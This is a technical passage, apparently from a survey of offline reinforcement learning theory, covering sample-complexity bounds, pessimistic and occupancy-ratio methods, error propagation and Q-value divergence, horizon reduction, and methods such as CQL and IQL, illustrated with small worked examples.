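The planted example would be easy if the data consisted of complete runs, because each run that began with action 2 would pass through a planted state and show whether that state led to X. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, trajectories do not help when the goal is to evaluate a given policy. The number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with $H$, even with a class of two functions and a coverage coefficient that grows only as $H^3$.

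Their explanation uses the same kind of grouping as Xie and Jiang. If every function in the class gives two states the same values, the class cannot distinguish them. In a very large state space, each state probably appears in the data at most once, so the data cannot distinguish them either. The learner's best option is to merge the two states and average their recorded transitions. The data must then cover the states that the policy would visit in this merged environment, which may be quite different from the real one.

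In one example, the evaluated policy spends every step from the third onwards in a state that makes up at least half the data. In the merged model, however, it appears to stay much longer in a different group of states. With 20 steps, it has at least a 2.7% probability of still being in that group at the end under the merged model, whereas the behaviour policy ends there in at most about one run in a million.

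To extend the result to trajectories, Jia and colleagues insert extra steps between the original ones. At each extra step, one action keeps the state and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution. The behaviour policy chooses between them at random, so after ten extra steps the state has almost certainly been redrawn and no longer depends on the earlier one. The trajectory then contains no more information than separate transitions would. The evaluated policy always keeps the state, so the extra steps do not change its value.

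They also prove a positive result. If $\bar C$ is the coverage coefficient in the merged environment, a variant of Xie and Jiang's method estimates the policy's value to within order $\epsilon$ from

$$n = O\left(\frac{\bar C\,H^6\,\log(|F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4}\right)$$

samples, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Xie and Jiang's condition is stricter than necessary, because $\bar C$ is never larger than their coefficient. But halving the error still takes about 16 times as much data, and $\bar C$ can be enormous.

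Trajectories do help under a stronger assumption about the class. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that the Q-function of every policy that depends only on the current state is linear in $d$ known features. Jia and colleagues assume realisability only for the policy under evaluation. With coverage of all policies, Tkachuk and colleagues can find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best from about

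$$\frac{C^4H^7d^4}{\epsilon^2}$$

complete trajectories, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof skips over states where the choice of action makes almost no difference. At the remaining states, the expected reward plus the value of the next state is always linear in the features, which restores completeness. The learner needs complete trajectories because it has to add up the rewards along each skipped stretch. The number of trajectories required no longer depends on the number of states, but it is still huge. With $C = 2$, $H = 10$, $d = 5$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the formula gives a hundred billion. The paper also doesn't provide an efficient way to compute the policy.

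### Pessimism over all consistent functions

A learner that has to choose a policy can avoid those whose values the data leave uncertain. It then needs coverage only for a good policy, instead of for all of them. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the choice of value function. For each policy $\pi$, they keep every function in the class whose estimated Bellman error is small:

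$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi) = L(f,f,\pi) - \min_{f'\in F}L(f',f,\pi), \qquad L(f',f,\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{D}\big(f'(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2.$$

The subtraction removes the part of the squared gap that comes from random transitions. It relies on completeness, because some $f'$ in the class has to match the average target. The method then values each policy by the lowest estimate that any remaining function gives at the starting state $s_0$, and chooses the policy with the highest such value:

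$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f:\,\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon}\ f(s_0,\pi).$$

Suppose an agent in the building starts in room D and stores its values in a table. For the policy that walks north to B and then east, every consistent function gives D a value of 0.81. For the policy that walks east into E and then north, consistent functions give D anything from 0 to 0.9, depending on the value of the edge room. The agent chooses the policy with the higher lower limit, so it walks north. It subtracts nothing from the well-supported value of 0.81, whereas methods that penalise each state separately can be too pessimistic.

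The proof compares the chosen policy with any other policy $\pi$. The true Q-function is among the functions kept for each policy, so the lowest estimate for $\hat\pi$ does not exceed its true return. That estimate is also at least as high as the lowest estimate for $\pi$, because the method chose $\hat\pi$. The shortfall therefore cannot exceed the spread of the estimates for $\pi$. By the identity that turns Bellman errors into value error, this spread depends on Bellman errors along the path of $\pi$, and coverage bounds those. If realisability and completeness hold exactly, the result is

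$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \le O\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\right), \qquad C_\pi = \max_{f\in F}\frac{\lVert f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\rVert^2_{d^\pi}}{\lVert f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\rVert^2_{\mu}},$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration and $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of the pairs that $\pi$ visits.

$C_\pi$ compares Bellman errors instead of probabilities, so it can be finite even when the policy visits states with no data. In the version of the opening example that ends after $s_1$ with a reward of 0.91, the Bellman error for a given $\theta$ is $0.55(\theta-1.82)$ at $s_0$ and $0.5(\theta-1.82)$ at $s_1$. A small error at the recorded state $s_0$ therefore guarantees a small one at the edge state $s_1$, and $C_\pi$ is below 1. Completeness also holds at the recorded pairs, which is all the theorem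 needs. The guarantee covers the edge state, but only because the function class fixes the correct ratio between the two states' values.

Xie and colleagues' method requires realisability and completeness for every policy in $\Pi$, and searching through those policies is usually infeasible. They also give a practical version, whose statistical error shrinks as $n^{-1/5}$ for general classes, so halving that error takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the original method.

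### Knowing the values without knowing what to do

Practical methods often learn only the optimal Q-function. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that realisability and completeness for that function alone are not enough when the data cover only the optimal policy.

In their counterexample, the agent first chooses between two actions, $u$ and $v$. One leads through a large group of intermediate states to state A, and the other through a second group to state B. The optimal value is 1 in both A and B. The agent earns it in B by taking action $z$, which appears in the data, and in A by taking either $x$ or $y$, neither of which does. The safe plan is to go to B, but all the intermediate states have the same value, so the Q-function does not show whether $u$ or $v$ leads there.

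The correct first action also has an immediate reward that is higher by a small amount $\Delta$. Detecting this difference takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or 10,000 if $\Delta$ is 0.01. Otherwise, the learner must find the same intermediate state in two separate records, which takes about $\sqrt{S}$ samples. The class contains only four functions, so estimating the values is easy. The remaining difficulty is choosing a policy that is safe under all four.

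Liu, Snyder and Wei bound the loss by the sum of an estimation error and a measure of how hard it is to choose the best action. Either a clear gap between the best and second-best actions or a penalty for departing from a reference policy limits the second term. Combined with completeness, either condition makes learning possible. Their analysis also gives the first guarantee for conservative Q-learning with function approximation.

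### Estimating visits instead of values

Another way to drop completeness is to assume that the learner can represent how often the policy visits each state-action pair relative to the data. This occupancy ratio is $\omega(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$. Zhan and colleagues combined realisability of such ratios with realisability of the values, and needed coverage of only one policy. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, need realisability only for the ratio. The policy's return is then a reweighted average of recorded rewards:

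$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\omega(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big].$$

In the building, a run that starts in D and goes north has discounted visit counts of 1 for D, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. Only the step from C gives a reward, which is 1, so the return is 0.81. This matches the earlier answer, but the calculation runs forwards from the start instead of backwards from the reward.

FORE repeatedly updates its estimate of the ratio by moving the current visits one step forward, then fits the result within its function class. It measures error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. Each forward step multiplies the divergence from the true ratio by at most $\gamma$, and the fitting step does not increase that divergence if the class contains the true ratio. FQE has no such guarantee without completeness.

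FORE still requires the data distribution to include the policy's starting pairs and every next pair the policy would produce from recorded states. Like Xie and Jiang's condition, this requirement excludes edge states. The ratio can also be harder to represent than the value. In the planted example, the ratio is zero at unplanted states and positive at planted ones, so the class would need a different function for each planted subset. FORE's theory also assumes the ratio is positive wherever there are data, which rules out that example.

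The fitted ratio can supply the weights that van der Laan and Kallus proposed for FQE in their earlier paper. With accurate weights and enough rounds, the error in Q over the states and actions the policy visits is at most $1/(1-\sqrt{\gamma})$ times the smallest error possible within the class. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is about 200 in general and 10 for linear classes.

When coverage fails, a modified version of FORE counts rewards only until the policy first reaches an uncovered state-action pair. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the return. Adding the largest return that could follow gives an upper bound. The policy that walks east from D and then north from E leaves the covered pairs after one step, with no reward so far. If each later step could give a reward of up to 1, the bounds are 0 and 9, although the true return is 0 with a wall and 0.81 with a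 door. The bounds are this far apart because the method assumes nothing about what lies beyond E except the limit on rewards.

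## How approximation error travels through Bellman updates

The error bound for fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because every Bellman update copies part of the next state's error into the current state's estimate. Errors therefore spread between states in the same way as correct values, and they sometimes grow as they spread.

### Leakage through a wall

Penedones and colleagues studied this without any mismatch between policies, since the policy under evaluation also collected the data. An agent moved at random, in steps of 20 units, through a walled area of 400 by 300 units. Circular zones gave a reward of 30, and the discount factor was 0.99. A small network took only the agent's coordinates as input and learned from 100 trajectories of up to 2,000 steps. The researchers computed the true values by averaging the returns of 1,000 simulated runs from each point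 on a grid.

One layout has two rooms with no door between them and a reward zone only in the lower room. Every true value in the upper room is zero, but two points on opposite sides of the wall can have almost the same coordinates, so the network blurs the boundary. The resulting errors stayed in a narrow strip along the wall with Monte Carlo but spread far into the upper room with TD. TD's values came out too high in the upper room and seemed to come out too low in the lower room. Because TD bootstraps, the blurred values near the wall affect the estimates for points further away. Penedones and colleagues call this leakage propagation.

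A better description of the state reduced the leakage. When the researchers used the known wall locations to transform the coordinates by hand, moving points on opposite sides of a wall apart, TD's values changed sharply at the walls and its error fell greatly. Two transformations learned from the trajectories gave smaller improvements. One came from a network that predicts how many steps separate two recorded states, and the other from predictions of the agent's average discounted future position. The researchers had to learn the second with Monte Carlo because TD would have caused leakage there too.

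### One wrong value in a chain

Penedones and colleagues also calculated the leakage exactly for a simple chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent moves right with probability $p < 1/2$ and left with probability $q = 1-p$, except that state 0 always leads to state 1. There are no rewards, so every true value is zero. Suppose the function class forces the value of state 0 to be $\alpha$, as a smooth network might next to a wall, and leaves all other values free.

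Monte Carlo gives every other state its correct value of zero. TD settles where each free value satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v_s = \gamma\,(p\,v_{s+1} + q\,v_{s-1}) \quad\text{for } s \ge 1.$$

The only bounded solution is

$$v_s = \alpha\,r^s, \qquad r = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4pq\gamma^2}}{2p\gamma}.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $r$ is about 0.956, and 64% of the error remains ten states away. At $\gamma = 0.9$, about 5% remains, and at $\gamma = 0.5$, about 0.001%.

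The factor $r$ is also the average discount accumulated by the time the agent first reaches the next state to the left. The Bellman equation therefore spreads a false value in the same way as a real reward, since $\alpha r^s$ is exactly what state $s$ would be worth if reaching state 0 ended the run with a reward of $\alpha$.

A result by Ollivier (2018) offers another way to understand the leakage. It applies to policies under which every transition is as common as its reverse, including random walks like these. For such policies, TD reduces the loss

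$$\gamma\,\lVert \hat V - V\rVert_{\text{Dir}}^2 + (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \hat V - V\rVert_\mu^2.$$

The first term measures errors in the differences between successive states' values, and the second measures errors in the values themselves. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the differences get 99% of the weight. A sudden drop from $\alpha$ to 0 is a large error in one difference, so TD spreads the drop over many states, even though this makes many individual values less accurate.

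Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 how bad the result can be when the function class is linear and the data follow the policy's own long-run distribution $\mu$. In the tighter of their two versions, which Penedones and colleagues adapt to the chain, TD's solution satisfies

$$\lVert V_{\text{TD}} - V\rVert_\mu \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;\min_{f\in F}\lVert f - V\rVert_\mu.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, TD's error is at most about 7.1 times the smallest error possible within the class. The looser version of this bound gives a factor of 100. In the chain with $p = 0.4$, the actual ratio is about 2.2. The bound does not show that leakage will occur, and Penedones and colleagues point out that the same proof gives the same factor for an update that causes no leakage.

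### Updates that move their own targets

When the data do not follow the policy's own distribution, the error can grow without limit, even if the function class contains the true values. The one-parameter class $V(s) = \theta\,\varphi(s)$ is again enough to show this, now with a feature of 1 at state $s_0$ and 2 at state $s_1$. The only recorded transition goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with no reward. All true values are zero, so $\theta = 0$ is correct. With step size $\eta$, the TD update at $s_0$ is

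$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(2\gamma\theta - \theta) = \big[1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,\theta.$$

If $\gamma$ is above 1/2, the bracket is greater than 1, and $\theta$ grows from any starting point other than zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it grows by 9.8% at each update and more than 11,000-fold in 100 updates. Raising the estimate at $s_0$ by one unit raises the estimate at $s_1$ by two, so the target rises by $2\gamma$, which is more than one unit, and the gap widens.

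FQE fails here too, because each round multiplies $\theta$ by $2\gamma$. BRM succeeds, because its loss $(\theta - 2\gamma\theta)^2$ is smallest at $\theta = 0$. The divergence also depends on $s_1$ being an edge state. If the dataset included a step from $s_1$ that ended the run with no reward, the update there would subtract $4\eta\theta$ from $\theta$, more than the update at $s_0$ adds.

### Overestimates at untried actions

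Learning an optimal policy introduces a further source of error, because the target uses the highest Q-value at the next state. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 too high on average. If every step of a long task added an overestimate of that size, the total would approach 152 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

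An agent that can act would try the overrated action and find it worse than expected. In a fixed dataset, only the recorded actions have outcomes that can correct their estimates. The maximum therefore tends to select untried actions whose estimated values are too high, and Bellman updates carry those values back to earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this problem extrapolation error in 2019. Many offline methods address it by lowering the values of untried actions or leaving them out of the targets.

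### Predicting divergence from the network's kernel

Selecting overestimates explains why values are too high, but not why they sometimes grow without limit. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace the growth to the way a network generalises. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small update at one input changes the output at another:

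$$k(x,x') = \big\langle \nabla_w Q(x),\, \nabla_w Q(x')\big\rangle.$$

Here $x$ is a recorded state-action pair, and $x'$ is the pair whose Q-value appears in its target. For a single transition, the error grows if

$$\gamma\,k(x',x) > k(x,x),$$

so that each update moves the target further than it moves the estimate. In the two-feature example, $k(x',x)$ is 2 and $k(x,x)$ is 1, which gives the same threshold of $\gamma = 1/2$.

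For a whole dataset, let $u$ be the list of gaps between estimates and targets. A small update changes it to

$$u_{t+1} = (I + \eta A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma K(X',X) - K(X,X),$$

where the matrices $K$ contain the kernel values for all pairs of inputs. The gaps grow if $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue as a warning of divergence. Their analysis leaves out frozen targets, and it assumes that the kernel's shape and the policy's preferred actions have stopped changing. Both did settle down in their experiments.

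On standard offline locomotion data, across a range of discount factors, the runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones whose Q-values eventually passed a million. The theory also predicts how the values will grow. In one run, a line fitted to the inverse size of the gaps between steps 450 and 500 reached zero at step 605, the same step at which training collapsed.

Ordinary networks are prone to this because they become nearly linear far from the data. In a two-dimensional example, an update at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as it changed the output at (0.1, 0.2). Actions at the edge of the permitted range therefore tend to get extreme values, and the maximum then selects them.

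Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard mean and spread, made the kernel largest at the updated point and smaller further away. It kept the Q-values stable in a test where weight decay and dropout, two common regularisers, did not. In a large ant maze, a method with only a weak pull towards the recorded actions began well, but its values then diverged and its score fell to zero. A strong pull kept the values stable but left the ant stuck in the maze. Combining layer normalisation with the weak pull gave stable values and consistently good scores.

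Yue and colleagues also trained on a random 1% of the individual transitions in nine locomotion datasets, so nearly every next state became an edge state. Values diverged for all the existing methods they tested, including conservative Q-learning. Layer normalisation prevented the divergence and raised conservative Q-learning's total score from 50 to 300. That is about 33 per task, still far below the average of more than 90 that the best methods reach with the full data.

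A kernel that is too local has the opposite problem of providing no useful values at unvisited states. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the trade-off with 50 states in a ring. The policy always moves to the next state, and state 25 gives a reward. The learner updates only states 1 to 40, so state 41 is an edge state and states 42 to 50 are absent.

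The researchers used bell-shaped kernels of different widths. The narrow ones fitted the trained states well but left the values of untrained states at zero. With Monte Carlo targets, the widest kernel predicted the values of untrained states better, although it could not reproduce the sudden change in value at the reward. With TD at $\gamma = 0.99$, the wider kernels diverged. With these kernels, an update never changes another state's value more than that of the state it is applied to, so no single transition meets the condition for growth. The instability must come from the combined effect of many updates.

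TD can also weaken a network's ability to generalise over the course of training. Lyle and colleagues split the value error in a table into patterns, each of which shrinks as

$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)},$$

where $t$ is training time and $\lambda$ describes how the pattern changes from one state to the next. An offset shared by all states has $\lambda = 1$, and an error that changes sign at every step has $\lambda = -1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second shrinks 199 times as fast as the first. TD therefore corrects local differences long before it gets the overall level right, and its early targets contain little of the broad structure that would help a network generalise.

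Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting Bellman targets makes a network generalise less between states. In Atari games with frequent rewards, updating the value of one state changed the values of other states less in trained networks than in untrained ones. A new network trained to copy the final values was less likely than the original to change its action when the image changed slightly. These agents collected their own data, so the size of the effect may differ in offline learning.

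### A billion transitions

If missing data were the main source of error, much larger datasets should help. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this with datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. The four simulated tasks were rearranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles with a robot arm, and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. The researchers removed test goals that might require generalisation beyond the data, and checked that the same kind of data was enough for versions with fewer objects.

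They began with four standard methods. Cloning and CRL do not bootstrap, while IQL and SAC+BC use one-step TD. The table shows the success rates of these methods, and of three others that shorten the task in some way, with 100 million transitions.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| CRL | 0% | 15% | 2% | 76% |
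| IQL | 0% | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| SAC+BC | 0% | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| SAC+BC with $n$-step targets | 0% | 71% | 21% | 91% |
| Two-level cloning | 26% | 6% | 4% | 27% |
| SHARSA | 36% | 96% | 64% | 53% |

More data often made little difference to the standard methods. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC scored 17% with 1 million transitions and 16% with 1 billion. It reached one of the five test goals fairly reliably and never reached the others. With 1 billion transitions, all four standard methods still scored 0% on the cubes. A larger critic had improved stitching in the box-moving experiments, but here a network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, was not enough, and BRM also failed.

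Park and colleagues suspected that errors build up with the number of updates, or backups, needed to carry value from the goal to the start. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, a row of states in random order, each with one correct action that moves the agent forward. The wrong action sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining.

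They compared ordinary one-step DQN with a version that looks 64 steps ahead. An $n$-step target adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_a \bar Q(s_{t+n},a).$$

If each regression on $n$-step targets adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^n)$. With the discount factor of 0.999 that the researchers used for the four main tasks, this bound falls from $1{,}000\varepsilon$ for one-step targets to about $20\varepsilon$ for 50-step targets.

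On locks with 256 to 4,096 states, the two versions had similar Bellman errors, but the one-step version had much larger value errors and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Within a run, the value errors increased with distance from the goal. Changing the network size, the learning rate or how fast the frozen copy is updated helped little or not at all. The data covered every state and action, so gaps in the data cannot explain the errors.

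The comparison was not completely even, because the 64-step version learned from unbroken runs of 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions, which provide long stretches of real outcomes that single transitions do not. But one-step DQN did even worse on this second dataset, so the lack of those runs does not explain its failure.

The main tasks only partly support the same explanation. SAC+BC with $n$-step targets used the same network as the ordinary version and did much better on the 20-button puzzle and in the maze, but it stayed at 0% on the cubes, even with a billion transitions. Two-level cloning, which first predicts a nearby intermediate target and then the action to reach it, scored 27% on the cubes without any value function, so value errors were not the only obstacle. Only SHARSA, which combines $n$-step values with a two-level policy, and a variant that also learns values for the lower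 level made real progress on all four tasks.

### Fewer backups

Longer targets reduce the number of backups but leave less room for stitching. In the earlier stitching example, a two-step target from $s$ includes the recorded choice at $w$, so it gives $s$ a value of 0, the same as Monte Carlo, while Q-learning gives 0.9. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that shortening the horizon can remove the information needed to identify the best policy, no matter how the learner uses what remains.

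Divide-and-conquer methods try to reduce the number of backups while still combining learned values. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, use the triangle inequality as an update rule for reaching a goal $g$ in a deterministic environment:

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g).$$

If the intermediate state $w$ always falls halfway between $s$ and $g$, each round doubles the distance covered. A path of 4,096 steps then needs 12 rounds, compared with about 4,096 one-step backups. But the maximum over $w$ again selects overestimates, and earlier methods of this kind scored zero on most of the robotics tasks in the paper. The new method avoids this by restricting $w$ to states between $s$ and $g$ on a recorded trajectory. It outperformed earlier methods on very long tasks.

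In *Transitive RL*, the intermediate state is a random point on the trajectory, so the values of the two parts it separates may not be accurate yet. Jeon and Lee repeat their midpoint split until only single steps remain, whose value is known to be $\gamma$, and then train the shorter segments before the longer ones. A segment of 1,024 steps needs ten levels of splitting.

Fewer levels do not guarantee a smaller error, since each product combines the errors of two estimates. If every regression makes the distance 1% too short, ten levels of doubling turn a true distance of 1,024 steps into about 926, while one-step updates can never produce an estimate above 99 steps, because $0.99 \times (1 + 99) = 99$. But if every regression is off by the same number of steps in the same direction, both methods end up with 1,023 times the error of a single regression. Divide and conquer therefore helps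 most when a network's errors are roughly proportional to distance.

Requiring the intermediate state to lie on a recorded trajectory also means that if no trajectory goes from $s$ to $g$, the pair receives no update, and any value for it must come from the network's generalisation. The rule can also underestimate distances when transitions are random. If an action reaches $g$ one time in ten, a single recorded success is enough for the rule to treat $g$ as one step away.

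*GTRL* (September 2026) addresses both problems by adding a one-step TD target to the divide-and-conquer rule. The TD target averages over the possible next states and needs no intermediate state, so it can update every pair. The products still carry value over long distances. The combination had the highest average success rate on 19 *OGBench* tasks, which included random transitions and tests of stitching.

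## Whether to use values at unvisited states or avoid them

A learner with a fixed dataset can deal with unreliable values in two ways. It can keep its Bellman targets close to the recorded data, so that guesses about untried actions don't spread to other states. Or it can extend the targets beyond the data and rely on a network or a dynamics model to guess well. Staying close to the data is safer, but it may ignore correct information about unvisited states.

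### Lowering the values of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) allows untried actions in its targets but lowers their values. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty to the squared error of FQE:

$$L_{\text{CQL}} = \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

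Here $\pi$ is the learned policy, $a'$ is the action it would take at $s'$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the Q-values of actions that $\pi$ chooses and raises those of recorded actions. If $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, one round of training with a table gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q(s',a')\big] - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

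Suppose there are two actions and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The learned policy takes the first action 80% of the time, while the behaviour policy took it 20% of the time. The first action's Q-value falls by $0.1 \times (4-1) = 0.3$, and the second's rises by 0.075. The state's value, averaged over the learned policy's choices, falls by 0.225.

The next round uses this lower value as a target. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of a state that leads to this one falls by 0.20, in addition to any deduction of its own. If every state had the same mismatch, the total reduction would be $0.225/(1-0.9) = 2.25$. The deductions add up along the policy's path as Bellman errors do, so a policy that repeatedly departs from the data gets a much lower value than one that departs once.

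The average deduction at a state is never negative, and it is zero only where the two policies match. Without sampling error, CQL therefore never overestimates a policy's value at the recorded states. With sampling error, $\alpha$ has to be large enough to outweigh the error, and the $\alpha$ needed gets smaller as the data grow. The basic proof assumes that values are stored in a table and that every action has some chance of appearing at each recorded state.

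In the building, suppose the wanderer had also gone back west from E to D, and that a network extrapolates a value of 1 for $Q(E,\text{north})$. Q-learning would then give $Q(D,\text{east})$ a value of 0.9, and the agent would go east from D instead of north, which has a well-supported value of 0.81. CQL lowers $Q(E,\text{north})$ until the recorded action, west, has a higher value. If the other deductions are small, $Q(D,\text{east})$ falls to about $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.66$, and the agent walks north from D. In the original dataset, the penalty has no effect at E because it applies only to states where a recorded transition starts, and the recording stopped in E.

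A common version of CQL replaces the average over $\pi$ with the soft value $V(s)$. The penalty at a recorded pair is then $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, which is the behavioural cloning loss. This version of CQL is therefore very similar to Reddy and colleagues' regularised cloning, except that it uses recorded rewards where theirs uses zeros.

### When the penalty amounts to one step of improvement

One-step methods are a simpler way to stay near the data. They learn the behaviour policy's Q-function from targets that contain only recorded actions, then improve on that policy once. CQL instead evaluates each improved policy, which takes more computation. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a penalty coefficient of 1, a method like CQL learns the same policy as a one-step method.

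The proof assumes a table, positive rewards and exact targets. It also replaces the squared error with a cross-entropy loss and applies the penalty to $\log(Q+1)$. Training then converges to

$$Q(s,a) = Q^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)\,\frac{\pi_\beta(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

Averaging this over the learned policy's actions cancels $\pi$ and leaves $V^{\pi_\beta}(s)$. Bellman updates therefore carry the behaviour policy's value to earlier states, whichever policy the learner is evaluating. The final policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $\pi_\beta(a|s)\,Q^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)$.

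This loses some of the benefit of stitching. In the earlier example of two episodes that meet at $w$, the behaviour policy's value for going from $s$ to $w$ is 0.45. If $s$ also had an equally common exit with a guaranteed reward of 0.6, the one-step policy would favour that exit, even though going through $w$ to the goal is worth 0.9.

CQL does not satisfy the proof's assumptions, but it can still behave like one-step learning. On a small grid designed to mislead one-step learning, Eysenbach and colleagues found that CQL made the same mistakes with a coefficient of 10 but behaved like Q-learning with a coefficient of 0.1. In the vast majority of 100 random variants of the grid, the suboptimal actions of CQL and one-step learning agreed far more often than expected by chance.

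One-step learning underestimated its policy's return on all four locomotion datasets tested, while a well-tuned CQL overestimated its policy's return on two. The CQL penalties that give good performance may be too weak to guarantee a lower bound on the return.

### Leaving untried actions out of the targets

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) aims to stitch trajectories together without evaluating any untried action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use two losses:

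$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(\bar Q(s,a) < V(s))\big|\,\big(\bar Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so errors have weight $\tau$ when $V$ is too low and $1-\tau$ when $V$ is too high. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average Q-value of the recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest Q-value among those actions. Statisticians call the values in between expectiles.

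At $w$, the recorded exits have Q-values of 1 and 0 and are equally common, so $V(w) = \tau$. With $\tau = 0.9$, going from $s$ to $w$ has a value of 0.81, close to the 0.9 that Q-learning gives. If only one recorded exit in ten led to the goal, the same $\tau$ would give $V(w) = 0.5$, so $\tau$ has to be higher when good actions are rare.

IQL applies the expectile only to the choice of action. The loss for $Q$ averages over random next states, which prevents a lucky transition from making an action look good. IQL then trains the policy to clone the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp\big(\lambda\,[Q(s,a)-V(s)]\big)$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. This step, called advantage-weighted regression (AWR), also avoids untried actions.

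*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a learner can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions. But IQL still depends on generalisation. In a continuous environment, where states rarely repeat, a table would have only one recorded action per state, and $V$ would equal that action's Q-value. Kostrikov and colleagues rely on the network to pool similar states, so that the actions recorded in one state affect the values of others like it.

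IQL also solves the problem at only some edge states. It avoids the gap in Fujimoto and colleagues' noisy datasets because it needs only the recorded next action. But where a recording stops, as in room E, the target for $Q(D,\text{east})$ contains $V(E)$, and the dataset has no action from E to train $V(E)$ on.

The choice of $\tau$ adds complications. In *IDQL*, Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) point out that it is unclear which policy would achieve IQL's values. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high $\tau$ reduced IQL's total benchmark score by 16.2%. Four other implementation choices, such as the policy's learning rate, each reduced it by 14% to 17%, so small differences between published scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

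### Untried actions that lead to recorded states

CQL and IQL treat a state-action pair as unfamiliar even if the action leads somewhere familiar. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow any action that leads to a recorded state. They assume deterministic transitions and assign values to pairs of successive states:

$$Q(s,s') \leftarrow r(s,s') + \gamma \max_{s''} Q(s',s''),$$

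where $s''$ ranges over the recorded states that the agent can reach from $s'$ in one step. If a door leads from E to C, then $Q(E,C) = 0.9$, although nobody has walked through it. The absent room F stays out of the calculation.

The method therefore checks whether the dynamics allow the agent to reach C from E, instead of relying on the missing value of E. Hepburn and colleagues prove that if this reachability is known for every pair of recorded states, the resulting policy is never worse than one restricted to recorded state-action pairs. In their example, a ten-by-ten grid maze, four trajectories covered 57 cells. The restricted policy reached the goal from 11 of those cells, and the new one reached it from all 57. But the researchers supplied the rule that neighbouring cells are connected, which could not be wrong because walls filled whole cells.

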